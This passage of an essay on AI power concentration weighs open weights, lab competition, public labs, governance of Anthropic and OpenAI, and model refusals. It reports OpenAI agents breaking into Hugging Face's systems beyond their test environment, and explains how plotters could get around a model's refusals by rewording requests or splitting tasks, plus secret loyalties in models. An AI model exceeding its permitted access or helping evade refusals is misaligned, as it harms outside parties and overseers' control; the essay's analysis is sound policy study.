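Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable enough model might help somebody make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions before release.

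Amodei also wanted the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on large-scale distillation. He too feared concentrated power, because an authoritarian government might build the strongest AI and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Whether that government published its weights wouldn't matter to him, since the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army. This argument is serious, but limits on chips and distillation would also slow the companies that publish the best open weights, which would give Anthropic some protection from competition whether or not he cares about that.

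Washington took roughly that course. By mid-October it had imposed no blanket ban on Chinese open models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). But on 19 November a new rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside the United States.

### Can open weights restrain a stronger lab?

A published model gives users good protection against losing access to a service. It also limits what a lab can charge for anything the published model does equally well. It gives less protection against a lab that keeps a stronger model for itself and owns far more chips than anyone who downloads the published one.

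K3 was behind the best closed models on the day it came out, and labs use their own models before selling them, so the gap was probably wider than public comparisons showed. A lag of some months may not matter much while progress is gradual, but it would matter more if a lab automated its research and progressed ten times as fast, as in the earlier example. If the best open model reached the same point six months later, the lab would by then have made as much further progress as it would have made in 60 months at the old pace.

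Chips make the gap larger. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI needs. If each cost $3 an hour to rent, the total would be $192 an hour, or about $1.7 million a year. A university or a medium-sized company could afford this, though few individuals could. A university with 640 such chips could run ten of these clusters, while a lab with a million could run 15,625. Both would have the same weights, but the university would lose any contest that depends on the amount of work done, such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws, unless many others helped it.

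Open weights might well help, because cloud companies could offer an open model to the public on a huge scale if a lab became threatening. But three companies control most cloud capacity, and one of them, Google, is itself a leading lab. Open weights would therefore be a check on a small group of AI developers only if these cloud companies cooperated.

The companies that publish the best weights depend on those whose power they are supposed to check. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad and expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. A person familiar with its operations estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is already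 behind schedule on a flagship model, partly because American labs have become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation, but one of the article's unnamed sources said the company had started distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use.

If those sources are right, two American labs and one US government department can noticeably slow the open models meant to limit their power. The delay may not last. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said he expected the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but that the shift to domestic chips could make Chinese developers harder to cut off later.

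Open access also depends on the maker choosing to publish each new model. The people who run Moonshot can't take K3 back, but they can decide not to publish K4, and the Chinese government could presumably make that decision for them. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal everything in them, either. Outsiders can test a downloaded model as often as they like without its maker watching, which should make a secret loyalty easier to find than in a closed model, but any loyalty they missed would be in every copy.

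I think open weights are most useful for limiting a lab's everyday power over its customers, and least useful if a lab makes a sudden advance and keeps it secret, which is the scenario that worries people most. They help more with tasks that need only a good model, not the best one, such as repairing known software flaws or checking a chatbot's answers for political slant.

### Keeping several rivals

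Competition widens access without requiring anyone to give anything away. If one lab's leaders behave badly or fall out, customers and employees can move to a lab with comparable models. Rivals also have a motive to expose one another. The public knows as much as it does about OpenAI's early power struggles largely because Musk founded a competitor and sued.

Competition between labs helps only because the others will probably still be working when one fails. This helps a lot if the failure is a boardroom collapse, but much less if a single reckless lab can do irreversible harm. Competition doesn't make any one lab's leaders more honest or healthier, and labs may cut corners on safety to keep up with one another.

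Some shocks would still affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together, because all three rely heavily on the same Taiwanese chipmaker and answer to the same government. One letter was enough to switch off Anthropic's best models in June, so three might have been enough to do the same at all three companies. Companies can also agree to stop competing. The merger Altman described to his staff would replace several small groups with one, and its supporters would presumably defend it as a safety measure.

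### Public and international labs

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, calls for a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists from many institutions could work near the frontier without joining a private lab. He offers this as an alternative to both closed labs and openness at all costs. He was prompted partly by Anthropic's decision to covertly make Fable 5 less useful to suspected competitors. The company reversed that policy after criticism, but his complaint was that its leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

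He compares AI with the early internet, which might have become a closed system run by telephone and computer companies. It stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could use without permission. The comparison has two weaknesses. Copying a protocol costs almost nothing, whereas training each new frontier model costs billions. And the open internet didn't prevent concentration for long, since Google and Amazon grew large by building on it.

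Konwinski concedes that the commons would never match the largest labs' budgets, but he hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards methods the labs overlook. Public models are still far behind frontier systems. In September 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, which they trained on a public supercomputer, and published its training data and methods. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as K3. Researchers can study such a model in full, but it couldn't replace a frontier system in an emergency. The commons would probably be more useful for producing independent experts, who could tell governments when a lab's claims were wrong.

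In a 2023 article in the Journal of Democracy, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed a network of publicly funded, non-profit labs in several countries. Under democratic oversight, the labs would develop defences against dangerous AI, cooperating but remaining independent. If one lab or its government tried to use its AI to seize power, the others would have systems good enough to resist.

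Bengio's plan separates control from access more sharply than the other proposals. He wants several institutions to have powerful AI but doesn't want them to publish it, because he also fears misuse. Ordinary people would have to rely on the labs and their governments to protect them. Having several institutions addresses a weakness of a single international project, which would be another small group with nobody outside it strong enough to object. The plan also requires the governments to remain rivals who check each other while staying friendly enough to share their safety research.

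International ownership can give countries fairly equal formal control. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, richer countries pay more but each member state has one vote. But CERN's research can tolerate slow decisions, and its results don't determine who wins wars. Governments would find it much harder to accept an equal vote on a technology they expected to determine their security. If their aims diverged, the most likely outcomes would be deadlock or a member leaving to build its own AI.

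### Spreading shares and votes

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that companies should develop AGI under a government framework for responsible development, with shares open to investors worldwide. He would also strengthen corporate governance and protect foreign shareholders against expropriation. He calls the model very imperfect, but thinks it is more inclusive than a national effort like the Manhattan Project and more practical than an international one like CERN, particularly if AGI arrives soon. The model relies on shareholding, which already exists, and a country whose citizens own part of the leading company has less reason to sabotage it or race against it.

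Wide share ownership is appealing because it depends less on goodwill than the alternatives do. Its main weakness is that richer people can buy more shares. The richest tenth of adults own about three-quarters of the world's wealth, so a company that sold its shares to everyone on equal terms would still belong mostly to them. Governments could help by buying shares for their citizens, but officials would then cast the shareholder votes.

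Owning a share of the profits is also different from having a say in decisions. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that Bostrom discusses, began in 1964 with members voting in proportion to their investment, and the American member started with about 61% of the vote. The other members had a stake in Intelsat's success but couldn't outvote the American member.

Even equal votes may not restrain managers. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that when thousands of people each own a tiny part of a company, none of them has much reason to supervise it, and the managers end up in control. Large investment funds now do some of this supervision, but they mostly look after returns. Shareholders would have less reason to remove a chief executive who was abusing power profitably than one whose illness was costing them money.

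A host government can also override the shareholders, as it did Anthropic's managers in June. Bostrom's protections against expropriation would then depend on the courts of that same country. An open share sale can also leave control concentrated. Under Anthropic's listing, the founders' special share outvotes all the others combined on general matters.

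## When is wider access more dangerous than concentrated control?

The main argument for leaving frontier AI with a few companies or governments, even if nobody much trusts them, is that one person with a private copy of a very capable AI system might be able to do a great deal of harm. This risk doesn't arise in the same way when millions of people share control of an AI company by voting, because no one can do much harm with a single vote.

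### Harms that one person can do alone

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia, partly so he could hunt them. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody could undo his decision.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin's rabbits as an example of the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can each do something harmful alone, the more likely it is that someone will. If each of n people independently has a probability p of doing it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, this probability is 4.9% for five people and 63% for a hundred. It is also 63% for a million people who each have a one-in-a-million chance, so even very rare motives matter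 if enough people have the means.

In the paper's model, everyone is well-intentioned and wants to act only if the act would do good, but they all estimate its value with some error, and the most optimistic person goes ahead. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the true value is one standard deviation below zero. One person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time, while at least one person in a group of five would do so 58% of the time. If five AI labs each had a model too dangerous to publish, the least worried lab would in effect decide for all of them whether to publish.

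Bostrom and colleagues suggest that when several people can each act alone, they should share their evidence, hold a majority vote, or demand stronger evidence than they would if only one of them could act. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely avoid the problem. These approaches might work for five labs whose leaders know one another, but they won't work for a million strangers or stop people who want to cause harm.

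Bostrom and colleagues admit that history fits awkwardly with their concern about people acting alone. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, even though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession and argues that acting alone has usually turned out well. But people may remember the successes better than the failures. In any case, few dissidents like Ellsberg could have killed millions of people by being wrong, so their record is weak evidence about someone who could.

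By the same formula, abuse is harder to hide when more people could expose it. If each of 100 employees has a 1% chance of exposing a plot, there is a 63% chance that somebody will. A company that replaced those employees with obedient AI would lose this protection.

### Harms that others can block

Some dangers shrink when more people have good AI. If the chief executive of one AI lab tried to seize control of a state, rival labs could expose the plot or help the government resist.

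Suppose each holder of a powerful AI system has a 1% chance of attempting something terrible. The table compares an act that nobody can stop with one that each of the other holders has an independent 50% chance of stopping.

| Holders | Risk if nobody can stop the act | Risk if each other holder has an even chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.3% |
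| 10 | 9.6% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 63% | Practically zero |

The numbers are invented, and the last column is optimistic because holders might collude or all depend on the same supplier. Wider access also lowers the risk only if holders are good at stopping one another. If each had only a 10% chance of stopping an attacker, going from one holder to ten would raise the risk from 1% to nearly 4%. Giving people a weak model while a lab keeps a much stronger one may therefore add attackers without adding effective defenders.

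Whether wider access is more dangerous than concentrated control depends on which kind of harm matters more. Slanting a chatbot or staging a coup takes time and gives other people a chance to respond, while releasing a dangerous virus may not. Cyberattacks are somewhere in between, because defenders can often fix a software flaw before an attacker uses it.

Defence would have to be extremely good to offset a large number of possible attackers. With a hundred holders, it would have to stop about 99 out of every 100 attempts to keep the risk as low as it would be with one holder and no defence. With a million holders, it could let only about one attempt in a million succeed.

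### The vulnerable world argument

Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might try to ban nuclear physics, but scientists would still work out the secret or leak it. Extortionists, fanatics and people curious to see what happens would then destroy many cities.

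Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His argument relies on three features of the present world: police can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. If these features persist and somebody invents a cheap enough weapon of mass destruction, disaster becomes very likely. He defines disaster as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world economy for over a decade.

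Bostrom doesn't claim to know that there is a black ball. If there is one, he thinks general protection would require much stronger global government and surveillance of everybody. He also discusses milder measures for particular dangers. For example, governments could require people to order DNA from a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Hosted access to AI is similar, because customers get the product while the provider can refuse dangerous requests.

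*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that inventions can be antidotes as well as weapons. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment, for example, would make bioterrorism less dangerous. When many people are inventing things, the antidote is more likely to arrive before or alongside the weapon, and faster progress shortens any gap between them. The essay adds that states have caused the worst man-made disasters so far (the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population), so a world government with total surveillance might be a greater danger than the one it was meant to prevent.

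The point about states is strong, especially if AI could make such a government permanent. The antidote argument is weaker, because it assumes that every dangerous invention has an antidote and that people will get it in time. If protection normally came ten years after the weapon, doubling the speed of progress would still leave five years without it. More than 80 years after Hiroshima, there is no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. Deterrence and the difficulty of making the bombs have protected people instead.

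### What happened to software security in 2026

Computer security is the best test so far of whether defence can keep up, because AI has made software flaws much easier to find. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Attackers have exploited only around 1.4% of them, a stable share, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck in Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Part of the increase comes from some organisations adding old flaws to their records, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) points out.

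A stable share of a doubled total would still mean twice as many exploited flaws. The counts disagree about how much attacks have really grown:

- VulnCheck found that exploited flaws rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 while recorded flaws rose by 45%, according to *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО* (2026).
- The US government's list of exploited flaws showed no rise by late July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026).
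- Google counted an average of 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

Even Google's increase, of about 70%, is smaller than the growth in recorded flaws, partly because software makers are finding many of the flaws themselves. Google found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one July Chrome update. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck thinks the strongest models are, for now, more likely to help defenders than attackers (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, 2026).

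Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it, and attackers are getting faster. The median time VulnCheck measured between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Clubic reports that attackers tried to exploit flaws in a supermarket refrigerator controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in a US government database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing repairs for the device in March. Investigators had already found that controllers from the same product line were compromised in the sabotage of refrigerators at about 700 French supermarkets, which France blames on an Iranian military unit. VulnCheck thinks the attackers it detected were opportunists unrelated to the sabotage.

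Rushing to install repairs can also break systems. Hendrix and Faler report November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and others, which suggest that this is happening.

These figures are fairly reassuring about AI as companies have released it, but they don't show whether everyone should have the strongest models. Limits on who can use Mythos may partly explain the low rate of attacks. Google's figures also end in August, only a month after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Attackers used 22 previously unknown flaws in August, compared with an average of 11 a month for the year, but one month is too little to show a trend.

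When only a few companies or people have access to an AI system, they can still harm outsiders with it by mistake. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Business Standard. The agents were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI had meant to keep them inside an isolated test environment.

### Why biology is harder to defend

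A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within a day, but a vaccine must be tested, manufactured and given to people while the disease keeps spreading. Amodei bases his warning about open models on this difference in speed.

There is no public count of biological misuse comparable to VulnCheck's figures for software, so the case for restricting access relies mainly on this imbalance between attack and defence. The absence of an AI-assisted pandemic so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because even if the risk were 10% a year, there would be a 73% chance of getting through three years without one.

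Safeguards outside the AI model could also stop such an attack. Somebody who wanted to make a virus would still need materials, equipment and some practical skill, and a DNA provider could refuse their order. Checks on DNA orders would help whether or not open models existed. But the checks would need to work in every country where DNA can be ordered, and they would be less useful if a model could guide a beginner around them.

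### More developers and a faster race

Some ways of widening access also create more developers, who may take risks to beat one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

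If nobody knows any team's skill, even their own, each team chooses a safety level s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. If μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A slight cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, so it has less reason to be careful in a crowded race, where it is less likely to win. Enmity, e, matters just as much as the number of teams. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five still run a 60% risk.

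Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows its own skill but not the others', and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only unskilled teams cut corners under these conditions, and they rarely win against many competitors.

Knowing more about rivals can also be harmful. In the two-team example with a 50% risk, letting each team see its own and its rival's skill raises the risk to 67%. Disclosing what labs' best models can do would help outsiders notice a dangerous lead, but it might also encourage a lab that was slightly behind to take more risks.

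The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single winner, no regulator, and customers who can't abandon a careless company. It counts developers rather than users, so selling chatbot subscriptions to another billion people wouldn't make this kind of race worse. Publishing a strong AI model's weights might, because other companies could build on them.

### Would someone with total power be kind?

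The choice between wider access and concentrated control becomes starker if AI gets so capable that anyone who controls it could take over the world. Two bloggers debated this case in 2026, assuming that AI will obey whoever controls it. After exchanging drafts for about a month, they still disagreed about whether it would be safer for one or a few rulers to have such systems than for many people to have them.

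One argument for concentrated control is that a ruler whom nobody could threaten would have less reason to be cruel. On this view, most people wish others more good than harm, and rulers have often been cruel because they feared rivals. With enormous wealth, even a slightly generous ruler could make everybody better off than they are today, and an honest AI adviser might help the ruler become a better person. If many people had such AI instead, the first to develop a new weapon with it could defeat the rest.

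The other blogger pointed to Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the people of the Congo horribly. His conduct depended on how much power he had over each group. A ruler with AI might not need to exploit people's labour, but could still push them aside, as American settlers pushed aside Native Americans, or impose a religion on them. Rulers also tend to prefer obedient advisers to honest ones. If several rulers competed, those who spent the least on ordinary people might have an advantage.

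Even the defender of concentration accepted that cruel people are overrepresented among the powerful, and put the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10% for the people most likely to gain control. A little overrepresentation is enough to produce a number like that. If one person in a hundred is sadistic, and such people are five times as common among those who reach the top, there is a 5% chance that the ruler is sadistic, which would be a terrible risk if nobody could ever remove them.

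The claim that secure power improves people is almost impossible to test, because no ruler has ever been completely secure. The closest evidence suggests otherwise. Brazilian mayors, for example, enriched themselves most where institutions were weakest. But those mayors had to worry about rivals and the next election, so a defender of the claim could reply that their power wasn't secure.

To support spreading power, the second blogger argued that the great famines of British India stopped after independence. That is good evidence for giving people a say in how they are governed. But an Indian voter can't use a vote to kill millions of people, so the example supports sharing control of AI more than it supports giving everyone a dangerous system. The blogger also expected defences to improve along with weapons, so that somebody else's AI could design a cure for a home-made virus. Defences would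 have to keep up with every kind of weapon, and people would still need to manufacture the cure.

Neither of them wanted either extreme. Both would rather nobody built such powerful AI, at least for now, or that it acted on human moral values instead of obeying its owner. The defender of concentration also favoured wide access to weaker models, including some that could help with serious cyberattacks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when a model becomes too dangerous to share. The leaders of the AI race will probably decide that themselves.

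### One Western project or several?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar consider a more practical choice between a single project, probably with close ties to the US government, and several competing ones. Neither option involves giving everyone the model weights.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, but China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up, which could cancel the benefit. In the racing model, when teams don't know anyone's skill, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Going from four teams to two would not reduce the risk if the remaining two became twice as hostile. Competition can also improve safety if customers want safer systems and can tell which systems are safer.

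A single project might be easier to protect from thieves. If each of three projects had a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 14%. One project with the same security would be safer, unless its greater value attracted much more serious attacks. Forethought thinks the US government could provide or require strong security at several companies, although Davidson and Hadshar say they are not experts on this.

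They worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have no Western rival able to detect a secret loyalty, and no commercial need to sell its best models. It would also be closer to the president than several companies could all be. For these reasons, their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, but they stress that they are very uncertain.

Their answer depends heavily on how they rank the dangers. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, and they doubt that the spread of extremely destructive technology is a greater risk than dictatorship. Somebody who thought a stolen model could soon help a small group cause a pandemic might accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer one project.

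They also think the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. A single project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt the model and sell access to it. Several projects could need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Another of their proposals would require the leading project to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. That would limit its lead without publishing the weights, but each buyer would give thieves another place to steal them from.

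## How can control be shared inside one AI project?

A single project can divide control among the people who run it. The simplest method is a threshold rule, under which an action such as retraining a model needs the consent of at least k of n people. A higher threshold makes abuse harder, but it also lets a few absences block a legitimate decision.

Suppose five people run a project. Each has a 5% chance of being willing to abuse power and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable for a legitimate decision. In the second and third columns of the table, the five are assumed to be independent. The last column adds a 3% chance that one cause, such as a dominant leader, makes all five willing to abuse power at once.

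| Consents needed | Risk of abuse | Risk of paralysis | Risk of abuse with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% | 24.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | Almost none | 41% | 3.0% |

With a threshold of three, the risk of abuse is the chance that at least three of the five members are willing. The chance that exactly three are willing is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.11%, and the chance of four or five adds very little.

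If the members are independent, three is a good threshold, since the risks of abuse and paralysis are both below 1%. With a 3% chance of a shared cause, raising the threshold from three to five barely reduces the risk of abuse, but still raises the risk of paralysis to 41%. Recruiting more people doesn't help either, since a group of nine with a threshold of five would also have a risk of abuse of about 3%. Cutting the chance of a shared cause to 1% would remove nearly two-thirds of that risk. So the number of people who must consent matters less than whether one person chose them all, pays them all or controls what they know.

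A company bylaw requiring several people to approve a decision restrains only those who follow it, but cryptography can make such a rule harder to ignore. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it and any two learn nothing. The key is the height where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one other point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, but two are compatible with every possible key. A lab could encrypt its stored weights with a key split this way, but its servers have to decrypt a model to run it, so the copy in daily use would have less protection than the copies in storage.

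### Boards, trusts and founders' votes

At SpaceX, one person can decide alone, because Elon Musk has a large majority of the votes. Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority how to vote their controlling share, so four of them must agree. If each founder had an independent 5% chance of being willing to abuse that power, the chance that at least four would be willing is about 0.02%. But the founders are far from independent. Two are siblings, the group left OpenAI together, and some of them met more than a decade ago, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Their fortunes also come from the same company, although they have pledged 80% of their shares to charity.

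If no majority of the founders agrees, the controlling share's votes generally split in proportion to those of ordinary shareholders, subject to a quorum, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. This lowers the risk of deadlock without letting three founders decide for all seven.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to be a more independent check. Its trustees, experts in AI and ethics, would gradually gain the power to elect most of the company's directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which lawyers who helped to draft the trust published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Anthropic told investors that the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company and can remove the directors they elect.

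The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), and they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but would normally have to do so through its directors. Before the listing, Anthropic had to warn the trust of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which presumably gave the trust's directors time to object.

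*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), describes the seven-seat board as it was on 7 October 2026, shortly before the listing. The trust filled four seats, common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected one investor. If the other three directors opposed them, the trust's four directors could win a vote only if all four were present and agreed. If each of the four had an independent 10% chance of being absent or disagreeing, they would have failed to win 34% of such votes.

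The trust had only three directors, because one had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a three-three tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For several months, the trust therefore had a majority formally but not in practice, and nobody had to break a rule for this to happen.

Anthropic chose the first trustees, but they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. That makes it hard for a chief executive to pack the trust with allies, but also hard for outsiders to replace trustees who become complacent. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October, so outsiders couldn't check whether it limited the trustees in other ways. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

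The founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees get special shares for this and a few other purposes, and their votes depend mostly on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. This power could protect the company from eccentric trustees, and founders who wanted to abuse it would have to persuade some of their staff. But those employees work for the founders, so the two groups may well make the same mistakes.

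At OpenAI, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. But when this structure took effect in October 2025, nearly the same people sat on both boards, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, so the foundation's board members would mostly have been overseeing themselves. One exception was Zico Kolter, who chaired the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release.

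The attorneys general of California and Delaware provide some of the missing independence, because OpenAI made commitments to them in return for permission to restructure. OpenAI would have to ask them to modify the agreement, and one critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if it did so should the structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price.

A board with enough votes to dismiss a leader may still be unable to replace them, because it can't force staff to work for a successor. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but the decision was reversed because staff and investors would not accept it.

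*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who could say no at Anthropic if its commercial interests and its mission conflicted. Directors who dismissed Dario Amodei might face six angry co-founders, thousands of employees worried about their shares, and the cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computers. The directors would be more likely to succeed if they could immediately give specific reasons and had a successor whom the staff would accept. Preparing in secret makes both harder, but consulting widely first gives the chief executive time to stop the dismissal.

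### Models that refuse

A model that refused to help with a coup would be a check outside the leadership. Forethought recommends that developers require this refusal in the documents that describe how their models should behave. It also recommends that models doing AI research refuse to get around security or insert secret loyalties.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should think and act, says Claude should refuse to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The document compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation past rulers needed. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how people are acquiring it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

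The comparison with soldiers is imperfect because copies of one model aren't independent. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 will help is only 12%. But 20 copies of one model will probably all respond in much the same way, so if the model has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 will help is about 90%. A million copies that all refuse would be a formidable obstacle to a plot, but one flaw in their training could make them all comply.

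Plotters can also respond to a model's refusal by starting a new conversation and rewording the request, whereas a soldier who refuses an illegal order will remember it and may tell somebody. If the model refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one works. Refusals are therefore more useful if somebody outside the plotters' control reads the logs. Even then, plotters could divide the plan into harmless-looking tasks, such as drawing up transport schedules, without telling any copy of the model what they are for.

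A model could also refuse when it should help. After a disputed election, each side may accuse the other of staging a coup, and the company's training would influence which side's account the model accepted. Michael's complaint that Anthropic was inserting its policy preferences into military operations would then be more justified. A narrow rule against helping to cancel elections or arrest judges would give the company less influence than a broad rule about legitimacy, but it would be easier to get around.

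The constitution applies to the general versions of Claude, and Anthropic has said that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. People with access to a model's weights may also be able to train the refusals away. Forethought therefore wants security strong enough to stop even senior executives from using a version without guardrails. It also recommends that several independent groups try to break each model's refusals.

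### Sharing models with other institutions

A president's staff with sole access to a frontier model could search the law for unused powers faster than anyone could object. Forethought recommends giving several independent institutions access to such models. Legislators could use the same model to find and close the loopholes first, and courts could use it to examine the government's evidence. Auditors would have a better chance of finding a secret loyalty in a company's model if they had a model as strong as the company's.

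The access would have to come quickly. In the earlier example of a lab whose research speeds up tenfold, a legislature that received each model three months late would be behind by what used to be 30 months of progress. It would also need staff who knew what to ask and enough computing power to run many copies of the model, because a committee with only a few copies could do much less than a lab running millions.

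No single company should be able to cut off access to the model during a dispute. A contract or law could guarantee access, and a cloud provider that the lab doesn't own could host the model. But extra copies of the weights would increase the risk of theft, and each extra institution would add people who might misuse the model.

Sharing information would be easier. Forethought wants labs to tell outsiders what their models can do, what rules they follow and how the labs are using their computing power. If a lab suddenly moved a third of its chips from serving customers to an unexplained internal project, officials could ask why without seeing the model weights.

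Forethought suggests that governments buy military AI from several companies and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The second measure is a kind of threshold rule, since a plot would need several commanders.

### Staff who object

Many of these checks depend on someone inside the company telling outsiders what is going on. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over how they had handled information.

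The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI let outsiders work from its offices for six days after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The outsiders were staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Korbak was their technical contact.

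OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*), but didn't say publicly what else it involved.

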